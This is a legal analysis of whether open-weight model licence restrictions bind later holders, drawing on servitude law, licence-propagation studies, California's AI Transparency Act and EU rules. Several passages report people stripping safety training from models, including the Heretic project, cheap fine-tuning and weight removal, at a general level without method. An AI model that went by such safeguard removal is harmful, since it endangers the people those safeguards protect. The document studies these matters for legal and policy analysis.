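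Molly Van Houweling's *The New Servitudes* (2008) compares licences on software and other digital works with older restrictions on land and goods. She takes from the older law a concern about information costs and also a concern that people who write a restriction cannot foresee everything later owners will want to do. A term that made sense at first may remain in force long after anyone benefits from it.

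This is a serious problem for a general-purpose model because people keep finding new uses for it. A ban on helping to run a power grid may be sensible while a model is unreliable but pointless after someone has fine-tuned it for that task and tested it thoroughly. In England, a landowner can ask a tribunal to remove an obsolete restriction, but the holder of a model can only ask the developer, which may have closed down or be impossible to identify. The restriction also has no natural end, because files do not wear out as records do. Models become outdated quickly, which reduces the problem in practice, but altered versions may stay in use much longer than the original.

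Restrictions can also reach people who do not know that they own a model. In *Personal Property Servitudes on the Internet of Things* (2016), Christina Mulligan examines how makers of everyday objects that contain software can use licences to restrict what buyers think they own outright. She warns that this could revive the servitudes that courts refused to accept. If a restriction followed the weights into a robot vacuum cleaner, the next owner could be subject to an acceptable-use policy without knowing that the machine contained a language model. Limiting the servitude to people with notice would protect that owner, but not a repair firm that knew about the model.

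The developer's interest in a later copy is weak compared with the interests in the older cases. Tulk owned houses beside the garden, so what happened there affected him. Dominion Coal needed a particular ship. Waring could lose broadcasting fees when stations played his records. A developer has no use for a stranger's copy of the weights, and weapons work mainly endangers other people. The developer might argue that misuse damages its reputation or brings demands for stricter regulation. Those are real interests, but the maker of almost any product, including kitchen knives, could claim them to support a similar restriction.

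### Whether a copied file is a thing

A servitude has to attach to a particular thing. Moxhay bought the same garden that Elms had owned, and Dominion Coal's charter concerned a single ship. Downloading model weights, by contrast, creates a new copy on a drive that the developer has never owned or sold.

The restriction would therefore have to attach to the pattern of numbers, wherever it appeared. That would make it a right over information that binds everyone, like copyright or a patent, rather than an ordinary servitude on goods. Legislatures created copyright and patents with limits such as expiry dates and fair use, and a servitude on a pattern of numbers would have none of them. Henderson and Lemley give the example of a dictionary publisher that tries to control how readers use the words they learned from it. Most people would find this bizarre because the publisher does not own the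 words.

Hand's objection would apply if a court tried to avoid this by attaching the ban only to the original file. If copyright did not protect the weights, anyone could copy them from the first downloader's drive and use the copy for weapons work, while the first downloader could not use the original that way. The ban would also be pointless, since the first downloader could make a copy and use that instead.

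A developer could cite the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, which confirms that in England a thing may attract property rights even if it is neither a physical object nor a legal claim against someone. The Act leaves the courts to decide which things qualify. The Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, mainly had crypto-tokens in mind. It thought that a digital thing should be *rivalrous* to qualify, meaning that one person's use of it interferes with another's. A token can have only one holder at a time, whereas a million people can run the same weights without affecting one another.

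Fine-tuning also makes the pattern hard to identify. A court would have to decide how similar the altered file must be to the original for the old restriction to apply. Copyright's test for derivative works would not help with unprotected numbers, because that test depends on protected expression.

The idea works best for a physical object. If a developer sells a drive containing model weights, with a label that bans weapons work, the drive can pass from buyer to buyer as the records did. A court that followed *Waring* might enforce the label against a buyer who had read it. The buyer could still avoid the restriction by copying the files to another drive, unless the developer also had a copyright.

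### A public-safety purpose

In *Waring*, the Pennsylvania court was willing to enforce restrictions that served a useful social purpose, and in *Whiteman*, Hand allowed that an exceptional reason might justify one. The restrictions that failed in the older cases mostly fixed prices or forced customers to buy other products from the same company. A ban on using a model for weapons has no such commercial aim, and it protects people who have no contract with anyone in the chain.

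The developer's case would be strongest if it asked a court to recognise only one or two standard bans, on uses such as designing a biological weapon that could kill large numbers of people. The court would enforce these bans only against holders with actual notice, and only by ordering them to stop. Few honest users would need to investigate a file's history, because few people have a legitimate reason to do what the ban forbids. The ban would also be unlikely to become obsolete. The rule would not let a publisher fix the price of a novel, because the court would be protecting human life rather than the owner's profits.

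Land law sometimes lets someone enforce a restriction without owning land nearby. In England, the Environment Act 2021 allows approved bodies to enforce conservation promises made for the public good against later owners of the land, and most American states have comparable statutes. A developer that releases dangerous weights could argue that a court should likewise let it enforce restrictions against later holders on the public's behalf.

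This argument largely answers the objections about cost and future uses, and it makes the remoteness of the developer's interest matter less. But a copied file is still not a physical object, and breaches are still hard to detect. Ease of detection was important in *Waring*. Anyone with a receiver can hear a radio station's breach, but a person can design a weapon on a private computer without anyone noticing. A ban on hosting the model for weapons work would satisfy the *Waring* test more easily, because a public website is visible.

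Legislatures decided which bodies could enforce conservation promises and for what purposes. Without a similar statute for model weights, a court would have to rely on the judgment of whichever company had released the model. Developers disagree about what counts as dangerous, and even a weapons ban can be controversial when it covers lawful work for a country's own armed forces. A broadly worded ban could also catch a researcher who tests whether a model gives dangerous advice. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers have few tools against misuse if their terms are unenforceable, but they would still prefer statutes to draw the line between good and bad uses.

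Hand gave a similar reason for refusing to help Whiteman. He thought courts should not settle a substantial conflict of interests without guidance from the common law or a statute on which side to prefer. A statute often already prohibits what the narrowest ban covers. Developing a biological weapon, for example, is a crime in the United States and Britain, so a judge would have little doubt about the public interest. But a servitude would then mostly just let the developer go to court too, since the criminal law already applies to every holder, including one who took the weights from an unlabelled repost.

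## Licence terms on Hugging Face and Meta's legal notice of 2026

Contract law and any servitude on model files both depend on notice, so a developer has a better chance of enforcing its terms against later holders if those terms stay with the model as people copy it. Researchers have measured how often that happens on Hugging Face and on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Developers have done little to enforce their terms beyond writing to the people and websites that share the models.

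### Terms on the most popular models

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. They found an explicit licence for 85 per cent of them but an acceptable-use policy for only 21.2 per cent. Permissive licences covered 61.4 per cent, and Apache 2.0 alone covered 223 models. A model's popularity did not predict how well its developer had documented it. Meta and Google consistently supplied licences and use policies, while some other developers of very popular models supplied almost nothing.

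The 21.2 per cent figure excludes Qwen models because Alibaba's usage policy is separate from their model cards and licences. Qwen models made up 19.2 per cent of the sample, so including them would have nearly doubled the figure. The sample also covered only popular models from one site, so it cannot show what terms accompany the many obscure copies that later holders use.

*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader count, covering about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Just under 650,000 had a licence. Licences with use restrictions, including Meta's and Google's as well as RAILs, accounted for 12.1 per cent, and ordinary open-source licences for 61.5 per cent. Those percentages must refer to the models that had a licence, so only about one model in twenty on the site had use restrictions.

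McDuff and colleagues describe these licences as increasingly popular. They cite an earlier study in which the share rose from almost nothing to over 20 per cent in the 18 months from mid-2022. If the two counts are comparable, however, the share has since fallen, though the number of restricted models may have grown.

A model's use restrictions may not include a weapons ban. McDuff and colleagues ran a website that let developers build their own RAIL from 10 compulsory bans and 15 optional ones. People created 308 licences in 14 months, and relatively few included the optional bans on warfare or on uses that risk injury or death. The researchers suspect that people left these bans out because they thought such uses were unlikely, not because they thought them harmless.

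### Labels without licence texts

On Hugging Face, the licence shown on a model's page comes from a tag that the uploader types into the model card. The tag can be "MIT" even if the repository doesn't contain the licence text. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked how often the text was missing. The study traced 124,278 chains, each linking a training dataset to a model and the model to an application on GitHub. It audited the 28,724 in which the dataset, model and application all had a label for one of three common permissive licences. A scanning program counted a licence as present if it found at least 90 per cent of the text.

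The licence text was missing for 95.8 per cent of the models and 96.5 per cent of the datasets. Only 3.2 per cent of the models had both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2 per cent of the applications. When a model had both, only 5.75 per cent of the applications that used it kept its notice. Models kept 27.59 per cent of the notices on their training data.

These licences contain no use restrictions, so the audit did not measure how often a restriction such as a weapons ban is lost. Developers with their own licences probably attach the text more often, because nobody can look it up under a standard name. The sample also excluded models with no recorded training data and models that no GitHub application used. Still, permissive licences require very little of people who pass on a model, considerably less than a pass-on clause does, and most uploaders did not include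 even a copy of the text.

### Licences that change along the way

People who fine-tune a model and post the result choose a new licence label for it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about 2 million models on Hugging Face, compared the labels of models with those of their derivatives. It found 162 kinds of licence. The researchers ranked the 20 most common so that 84 per cent of all changes moved down the list, broadly from restrictive and commercial licences to permissive ones and those in the GPL family.

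The study used Google's Gemma models as an example. Their licence required anyone who passed on Gemma or a derivative to give the recipient a copy of the agreement, so someone who simply relabelled a derivative as permissive would appear to have broken it. The 84 per cent figure covers only cases where a label changed, and does not show how many derivatives kept the original terms. A comparison of this kind would also miss models whose origin was concealed.

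*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced licences along 232,270 chains into the applications that use the models. It grouped RAILs and Meta's Llama licences into one category. When a model had a licence in this category, the application's licence stayed in the category in only 4.2 per cent of cases and was permissive in 77.9 per cent. Of the 321 applications with a known licence that used StarCoder, a code-writing model with a RAIL, 314 did not carry the restrictions forward. Permissive licences were kept from dataset to application 95.1 per cent of the time. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) had found much the same pattern, with 91.9 per cent of permissive licences kept from model to application.

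The 4.2 per cent figure probably overstates how many people broke a pass-on clause. The researchers found the applications by searching GitHub for code that loads a model by its Hugging Face name. Such an application need not contain any weights, because the user's computer can download them from the model's own page, which still carries the original licence. A programmer can put an MIT licence on the application's code without claiming to relicense the model. But if the programmer runs the application as a public service, that counts as distribution under the BLOOM and Stable Diffusion licences. The study did not separate these situations.

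Jewitt and colleagues point out other limits. They compared labels, not the full legal texts, and could draw only on the 7.1 per cent of Hugging Face models that declare their training data. They also chose popular models, and it is unclear whether less popular ones would do better or worse.

The result is more useful as evidence about notice. Someone who reads only the application's page sees a permissive label and no ban, so it is hard for the developer to prove that this person knew about the restrictions. In the running example, every repost with an MIT label creates more holders without notice.

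### Developers that changed their own licences

Some later models have no use restrictions because the developer dropped those terms from the licence. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 under a licence that banned military use. A month later it released its reasoning model, R1, under the MIT licence, and in March 2025 it released an updated V3 under the same licence. Chae and colleagues describe DeepSeek's main models as having use restrictions, which is true of the original V3 but not of R1.

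Early versions of Stable Diffusion had a RAIL, which restricted some uses but allowed commercial use without payment. In 2024 Stability AI put Stable Diffusion 3 under its own community licence, which keeps usage restrictions in an acceptable-use policy and requires businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue to buy a separate licence.

American developers have also moved towards permissive terms. OpenAI did so with its two open-weight models, and Meta with Muse Glimmer. The programmer Willison (2026) called Meta's choice of Apache 2.0 "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". Alibaba mostly uses Apache 2.0 for Qwen. Users who dislike custom terms can now choose among several strong models without them, so developers who want their models adopted are under pressure to avoid such terms.

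A new licence does not change the terms of earlier models, so Meta can still object to what people do with Llama. But the old restrictions lose much of their practical value once Meta offers a newer model without them, since a weapons designer, for example, has little reason to break the Llama licence if Muse Glimmer can do the work.

### Enforcement and the notice to the Heretic project

In 2025, Henderson and Lemley found no case in which a model developer had sued for damages or an injunction under its use restrictions, and none appears to have done so since, as of early December 2026. One reason may be that breaches are hard to detect. McDuff and colleagues explain that existing tools can help to find a restricted model inside a program but are much less able to show what people do with it.

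A modified model is easier to find when it is on a public website. In May 2026, a company acting for Meta sent a legal notice to the Heretic project, which publishes versions of open-weight models with their safety training removed. The project then removed its modified Llama models from every repository it controlled, according to *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, Techyon's summary of the project's statement. In the statement, the project called this "recanting". AI-Radar reports that the project also mocked Llama's low place in a public ranking, behind 168 models from 23 competitors, and mentioned the lawsuits and investigations over how Meta had made Llama.

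Neither account gives the legal ground for Meta's demand, and the notice does not appear to be public. Meta may have claimed copyright, as it did in 2023 over the leaked LLaMA model. A claim for breach of contract is at least as plausible. Meta's use policy for Llama 4 forbids users from deliberately removing safety measures, and if the project had accepted similar terms, it was in the same position as the first downloader. Meta would then not have needed a copyright in the weights or a legal theory that binds later holders.

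The project's decision to comply is weak evidence that Meta had a good claim, because refusing would have meant a dispute with a very large company over models the project itself considered outclassed.

The removal was also small compared with the number of modified models in circulation. In The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the project's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, said that people had used its software to make more than 3,500 modified models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Those figures cover models from several developers. The project could delete its own uploads, but not those of other users or copies already downloaded.

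### Why a host may act without a court ruling

If an uploader ignores a letter or is anonymous, the developer can send a DMCA notice to the website that hosts the files. The host has little reason to ask whether copyright covers weights, because leaving the page up exposes it to some legal risk, while removing one model out of millions does it very little harm.

A host can also act under its own rules. Uploaders agree to the site's terms when they open an account, so the host has a contract with the person who posted the model even if the developer does not. In its notice over LLaMA, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove the material and to act against the account holder under GitHub's abuse policy or terms of service. This approach avoids most of the privity problems, because the developer only has to persuade the host that the upload breaks the host's rules.

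Hugging Face has sometimes taken other people's terms into account. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* describes how one of the company's founders removed a model that imitated the Chinese president singing. The founder said that making models for political purposes broke the terms of the separate software underlying the model, and that impersonation without consent broke Hugging Face's own terms. A court might have asked whether the uploader had ever agreed to the software's terms. Despite the removal, Hugging Face went on hosting models that did essentially the same thing with President Biden's voice.

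Hugging Face has also been uneven in its treatment of models with their safety training removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site had more than 6,500 models labelled this way in July 2026. Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, but a model without safety training is not necessarily designed for any of these purposes. In early October the company removed a version of the model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had explicitly marketed for cyberattacks. It left other modified models from the same uploader online and did not answer questions about the difference.

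A developer that relies on a host to remove a model depends on the host's view of what is harmful. If the licence restricts use, the developer can at least point to a broken term. Apache 2.0 and MIT don't restrict use, so removal of a model released under either depends almost entirely on the host's policy.

A company that develops models itself may soon control that policy. Hajdari (2026) reports in *Nvidia to buy open-source AI hub Hugging Face for $12.9bn* that Nvidia agreed to the $12.9 billion purchase in September 2026. Nvidia publishes open-weight models under its own licence, so it would be deciding complaints from its competitors. It might enforce licence terms more consistently than Hugging Face has, since it has its own terms to protect, but the purchase does not oblige it to.

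### Copies beyond the host's reach

Removing a model from one site can move it to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced a ban on models that recreate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Users organised to save the models, and more than 5,000 soon appeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Civitai was enforcing its own rules, not a developer's licence, but a developer enforcing a licence would also have to find each new copy and persuade another host to act.

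Hosts in other countries are subject to different laws. The Heretic Project noted on its discussion page that almost all its models were on Hugging Face, an American company, and that a few users had uploaded some to a Chinese site. The DMCA is American law, so a developer would have to use whatever complaints procedure the Chinese host has or sue under Chinese law. The project also opened a mirror in Germany, but it held the source code of the project's software and did not bring back the Llama models.

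A notice cannot stop a torrent or remove a private copy, although the developer might get a website to remove its link to the torrent. In the running example, a successful notice would take down the first downloader's repost, but the two later holders could continue their weapons work.

Taking down the repost could still prevent some misuse, because many people look for models only on the main sites. Stokel-Walker quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, who accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but sees a difference between that and offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed. A notice sent soon after a model appears should have more effect than one sent after thousands of downloads.

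Hosts could also help the original terms reach later holders. Chae and colleagues suggest requiring people to acknowledge safety information before they download a model, and attaching machine-readable records that carry forward through each fine-tuned version. Hugging Face already lets uploaders name the model theirs is derived from, so it could automatically show the original licence on the derivative's page. An uploader could leave that field blank, but McDuff and colleagues think *fingerprinting*, which aims to identify a model from its distinctive features, might eventually reveal where it came from. Showing the licence would give later holders notice of the weapons ban. If the host also required them to accept the developer's terms before downloading, the developer would have a contract with each of them, even if they got the model from someone else's repost.

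## California's AI Transparency Act and the choice of release conditions

A legislature can impose duties directly on holders and hosts, so nobody has to prove that a holder or host agreed to a licence. California's AI Transparency Act first required developers to put a particular term in their licences. Two months after that requirement took effect, the state replaced it in the Act with duties that apply to licensees by law.

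California's AI Transparency Act deals with fake pictures, video and sound. It requires AI systems to include a *latent disclosure*, a hidden mark that software can read, in their output. Anyone who holds the weights may be able to switch off the marking, so California had to decide who is responsible when that happens.

### The licence term that California required

The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), or SB 942, covered the developer of any generative AI system that had more than a million monthly visitors or users and was publicly accessible in California. It required a hidden mark in the system's output that gave the developer's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier. A developer who licensed the system had to require by contract that the licensee keep the marking function. If the developer knew that a licensee had disabled it, the developer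 had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system.

Henderson and Lemley treat this as an example of policymakers relying on private terms that may not be enforceable. Their criticism applies more to the contract term than to the licensee's duty to stop. That duty came from the statute, so a licensee could not escape it by showing that the weights had no copyright or that federal law preempted the contract.

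The duty still applied only to licensees. Suppose the model in the running example makes images, and the first downloader disables the marking before reposting the model. The developer could revoke the first downloader's licence, but a holder who downloaded the repost without accepting any terms would have no licence to revoke. The result might differ under a licence that automatically covers every recipient, as the GPL does. Even then, the developer would have to find out who the recipients were.

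SB 942 was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but a 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed it to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other businesses. According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), those duties start in January 2027 for hosting sites and large online platforms, and in January 2028 for makers of cameras and recorders.

### The dispute over revoking open licences

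By the time the Act came into force, the legislature was rewriting it through another bill, SB 1000. In June 2026 GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs in opposing the bill's rules on revocation. They argued that open-source licences are meant to be permanent and irrevocable, because people who build on shared code need to know they can keep using it.

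Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, replied that the companies had misdescribed free-software licences, and that their AI systems were not free software anyway. In a draft letter to senators, the Software Freedom Conservancy cited section 7 of GPLv2 and section 12 of GPLv3, which require a distributor who cannot obey both the licence and some other legal duty to stop distributing the program.

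Kühn is right that free software licences can allow termination, since people who break the GPL lose their rights under it. But the two sections do not let an author cancel the licence of someone who has followed its terms. Apache 2.0 also expressly makes its copyright permission irrevocable. A developer who had already released a model under Apache 2.0 would therefore have struggled to obey an order to revoke the licence.

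The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a staff analysis of the bill, explained that the June draft changed the licensing language to fit common licensing practices. It also reported that TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill left developers to police their licensees and wanted licensees to be directly responsible.

### The duties since September 2026

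California enacted SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. The law firm Morrison Foerster's note *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new system as one of notice, remediation and reporting. Developers no longer have to put any term in the licence, but when they provide the licence they must tell the licensee what the Act requires.

If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to either end the licensee's permission or send a notice. A licensee who receives the notice must either restore compliance or stop using and sharing the system, including any copies and modified versions, and must report back within 96 hours. If the licensee does neither, or sends no report, the developer must tell the state's Attorney General. Developers do not have to monitor or investigate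 their licensees, according to the text of the law published by CalMatters (2026).

The option to send a notice solves the problem with Apache 2.0, because the developer can comply without revoking the licence. A notice may also be more effective than termination, because the statutory duty to stop now falls on a licensee who "receives a notice", and the Act no longer has a separate rule for someone whose licence has simply ended. The developer may have only copyright and contract claims against that person.

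SB 1000 made a more important change for later holders by removing the threshold of a million users. The Act now covers any person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. The first downloader, who fine-tuned the model and posted the result, has probably produced such a system. The company that built a public website on the model probably has too, even if it used the unlabelled repost. If so, each must make sure that its system marks its images, whether or not a licence requires it.

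If the two later holders run the model only for themselves, their copies are not publicly accessible, so the Act does not cover them as producers. They are not licensees either, unless they accepted the developer's terms or the licence covered them automatically. They can therefore make unmarked images in private, whether or not they knew about the developer's terms. The service user has no duty under the Act.

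Only the Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue under the Act. Morgan Lewis notes that private parties have no right to sue, so a developer cannot use the Act against a later holder. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation for developers, large online platforms and device makers. SB 942 originally applied penalties only to developers. Officials could seek only an injunction and legal fees against a licensee who would not stop. The current wording applies the penalty to any "violator", which should include licensees and hosting sites, although the daily counting rule does not mention them.

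### What hosting sites must do from 2027

From 1 January 2027, AB 853 prohibits websites that offer source code or model weights for download from knowingly making available a generative AI system that does not place the required marks. SB 1000 left this rule in place. It applies to hosts of any size and, now that the user threshold is gone, to models made by individuals as well as large companies.

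This part of the Act does the most to stop reposts. If the developer tells Hugging Face that a modified model no longer marks its images, Hugging Face then knows about the problem and has a legal reason to remove the model. The developer does not need a copyright in the weights or a contract with the uploader. Torrents are harder to deal with because people may share the files without going through a website.

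It is unclear how the rule applies to open-weight models in general. The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with", but the software that runs a model often adds the mark, and anyone can edit that software. Users could turn off the watermark in the original release of Stable Diffusion by removing one line of code. The duty applies only "to the extent it is technically feasible", and the Act does not specify whether that excuses open-weight developers from making the mark hard to remove. A court would probably excuse them, because otherwise it would have to treat the Act as a ban on publishing open-weight image models, which would be surprising for a law about labelling.

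AB 2713, enacted the same day, concerns the images themselves. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), large online platforms must detect these marks from January 2027, show users what they contain, and not knowingly strip them. Platforms cannot detect marks in images made with the marking switched off.

California's approach would be harder to apply to a ban on weapons work, because a host can test whether a model marks its pictures but not what a downloader plans to do. The marking duty also excludes text, which is mostly what someone designing a weapon would want from a model.

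### How the EU treats safety terms

The European Union's AI Act affects licence terms in another way, by giving developers of some open-source models lighter duties. A developer of a general-purpose model must normally prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, and a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there. The Act waives these duties for models under a free and open-source licence if the weights and certain information about the model are public. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not cover models with *systemic risk*, generally the most powerful ones.

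Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a custom licence does not qualify as open source if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, forbids redistribution, or requires a separate licence once a company has a certain number of users. The Llama licence would therefore not qualify, because companies with more than 700 million users need a separate licence from Meta.

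Under the guidelines, a licence can still qualify if it has specific terms that reasonably restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. A ban on designing biological weapons should easily meet this test, but a ban on training competing models should fail because it has no safety purpose. Some restrictions in responsible AI licences are harder to classify, such as BLOOM's ban on publishing generated text without saying that a machine wrote it.

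This gives developers a reason to drop commercial restrictions and keep a short list of restrictions on seriously dangerous uses. But it gives them no reason to add a safety term, because a model under plain Apache 2.0 gets the same exemption with less legal doubt. The exemption mainly saves paperwork, and developers of the most powerful models do not qualify for it.

The exemption also does not require a safety term to be enforceable against later holders. The EU regulates some of those holders separately. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's computing power. Most people who fine-tune a model use far less.

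### Conditions a developer can choose

A developer who wants to prevent weapons work still has to decide how to release the model. The cheapest choice is a *public licence with use restrictions*. The licence binds the people who accept it, but once someone reposts the model without the terms, it binds few of the people who take that copy. Anyone can study the model, which is a large advantage for research, but Henderson and Lemley warn that broad terms can discourage good-faith work. The developer could reduce that problem with an express exception for safety testing.

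A *gated download* with an identity check and a signed contract gives the developer much better evidence than a click does. The contract can name the university or company as well as the individual, forbid sharing, and require the recipient to store the files securely. The developer can also give each recipient a slightly different copy to trace leaks. Under Judge Alsup's reasoning, a contract negotiated by two sophisticated parties should also be safer from preemption.

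One leak can still defeat the arrangement, as happened with Meta's LLaMA. The developer can sue the leaker if it can identify them. Trade secret law may also help briefly, because the recipients promised to keep the weights confidential. Restricting access shuts out independent researchers and lets a company choose who examines its product. The EU guidelines allow reasonable identity checks, but a developer that bans redistribution would lose the open-source exemption.

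In a *staged release*, the developer gives access to a few people first and widens it if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing a small version in February and the largest in November. In a report quoted by Henderson and Lemley, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) mentioned the possibility of requiring staged release, or agency approval of model licences before the weights are released.

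In a staged release, each group is bound only by the terms it accepted, and a leak of the full weights at an early stage turns it into a general release. Staging lets the developer stop before the last stage, an option that no licence term can restore after the full weights have been released. Researchers outside the first group have to wait for access, and competitors may publish their own version in the meantime, as two graduate students did with the largest GPT-2 model before OpenAI released the original.

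With *hosted access only*, users never receive the weights. The company has a contract with every account holder, can watch for misuse and can close accounts. The weights would leak only if an employee or intruder took the files, and the company could then use trade secret law, at least at first. This option gives the developer the most control, though Henderson and Lemley cite research in which less than a dollar's worth of fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service removed ChatGPT's safeguards. Monitoring may also require the company to look at confidential information.

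Hosted access restricts research the most. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights or test the effects of changing them, and they cannot repeat an experiment after the company withdraws the model. The company can also suspend a researcher whose tests break its terms.

Finally, the developer can release the model without restrictions and *rely on general law*. Criminal law and tort law bind every holder, including anyone who gets the model through a leak. In 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make fake nude pictures of real people. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, such sites had received over 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The city did not need a licence, a copyright or a model developer's help to sue.

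General law doesn't make models less open, but officials usually enforce it after someone has done harm or taken steps towards it, and they have to find the offender, who may be in another country. These limits are tolerable for harms that courts can stop or compensate, but much less so for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. For a model that could give real help with such a weapon, only conditions that keep the weights from spreading offer much protection.

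### The argument over safety terms

Henderson and Lemley prefer statutes to what they call "private fiat", and worry that officials will accept licence terms in place of rules. When the NTIA asked in 2024 whether open models might harm people's rights, for example in health care or housing, Meta pointed to the bans in its Llama 2 use policy. If those bans are unenforceable against most holders, a government that relied on them would be less protected than it thought.

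California's experience partly supports their view. The state replaced the compulsory licence term with duties that reach people a contract would not bind. But it also shows how unsettled a statute can be. The legislature amended the Act in 2025, before it took effect, and again two months after it did. SB 1000 also ended any pending lawsuit over conduct that the new version allowed. A developer can change the licence terms for its next model faster than a legislature can amend a statute.

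Henderson and Lemley also advise developers to rely more on technical measures, but their own evidence suggests that these are weak for open weights. In one study they cite, removing three per cent of a model's weights disabled its safeguards. Researchers are developing models that resist harmful retraining, but this resistance makes misuse slower and more expensive without preventing it. It would probably deter casual users more than well-funded ones.

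Other researchers think the terms are worth improving. McDuff and colleagues, who include Danish Contractor, one of the originators of responsible AI licences, point out that licences often ban the same things in different words. For example, BigScience, Meta and Google all ban harassment but define it differently. The researchers favour standard clauses and mention a recent technical standard from the engineering body IEEE that could help. They also want a public system for reporting breaches, because a small developer cannot watch every user.

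Standard wording would make licences easier to check but would not create a contract with someone who never agreed. McDuff and colleagues seem to accept that the licences need support, and they warn that people will become cynical about them if nobody can detect violations.

Kate Downing, a lawyer who specialises in open-source licensing, argues in *AI Licensing Can't Balance "Open" with "Responsible"* (2023) that the restrictions are too vague for careful companies to follow. Stable Diffusion 2's licence, for example, forbids exploiting the vulnerabilities of a group of people to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause psychological harm. An advertising agency could not easily tell which of its campaigns that covers, and a judge might disagree with the developer's interpretation.

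The Open Source Initiative objects to use restrictions, even clearly written ones. Its 2024 definition of open-source AI requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, partly because keeping track of many authors' lists of forbidden uses is a burden. McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that their licences contradict this freedom. They also note that not every public body shares the Initiative's view. PEReN, a French government centre that advises on digital regulation, prefers very open models with a licence that rules out unethical use.

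A short weapons ban with the same wording in every licence would answer most of Downing's objection and make checking easier, but it would still deny users the freedom the Initiative requires.

### Whether doubtful terms still deter companies

Defenders of safety terms can argue that a term does some good even if a court would not enforce it. A company with a legal department is likely to read the licence, and its lawyers may prefer to avoid a dispute over an untested point of law. A determined criminal would ignore the term even if it were enforceable.

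Some evidence for this comes from employment law. In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020), Starr, Prescott and Bishara analysed a survey of about 11,500 American workers, some of whom had signed promises not to join a competitor. Those who had signed changed jobs less often, even in states where courts do not enforce such promises, and workers in those states often gave the promise as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer. Workers who thought a lawsuit likely were more inclined to give this reason. This limits the comparison with model licenses, because a company's lawyers can find out that no developer has ever sued over a use restriction.

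Meta's ban on military use is a more direct example. In November 2024, Meta announced an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. That suggests the ban mattered to large companies, or at least that Meta thought it did. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an early Llama model without permission. Two events prove little, but they fit the idea that a ban mainly affects organisations that want a good relationship with the developer.

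The evidence about smaller users suggests the opposite. In nearly all the applications that Jewitt and colleagues found using StarCoder, the developers dropped its restrictions, though some may not have had to keep them. A better test would compare what companies do with similar models under restricted and permissive licences, but nobody appears to have done this.

Deterrence can also discourage lawful uses, because a cautious company may avoid anything a vague term seems to cover. A hospital might not use a model to summarise patients' records if the licence bans medical advice. A narrow weapons ban would discourage far fewer lawful uses, so it is probably worth including even if it deters only a few companies. But such a ban is a poor reason to release weights that the developer would otherwise consider too dangerous, since most of the people it deters would not build the weapon anyway.
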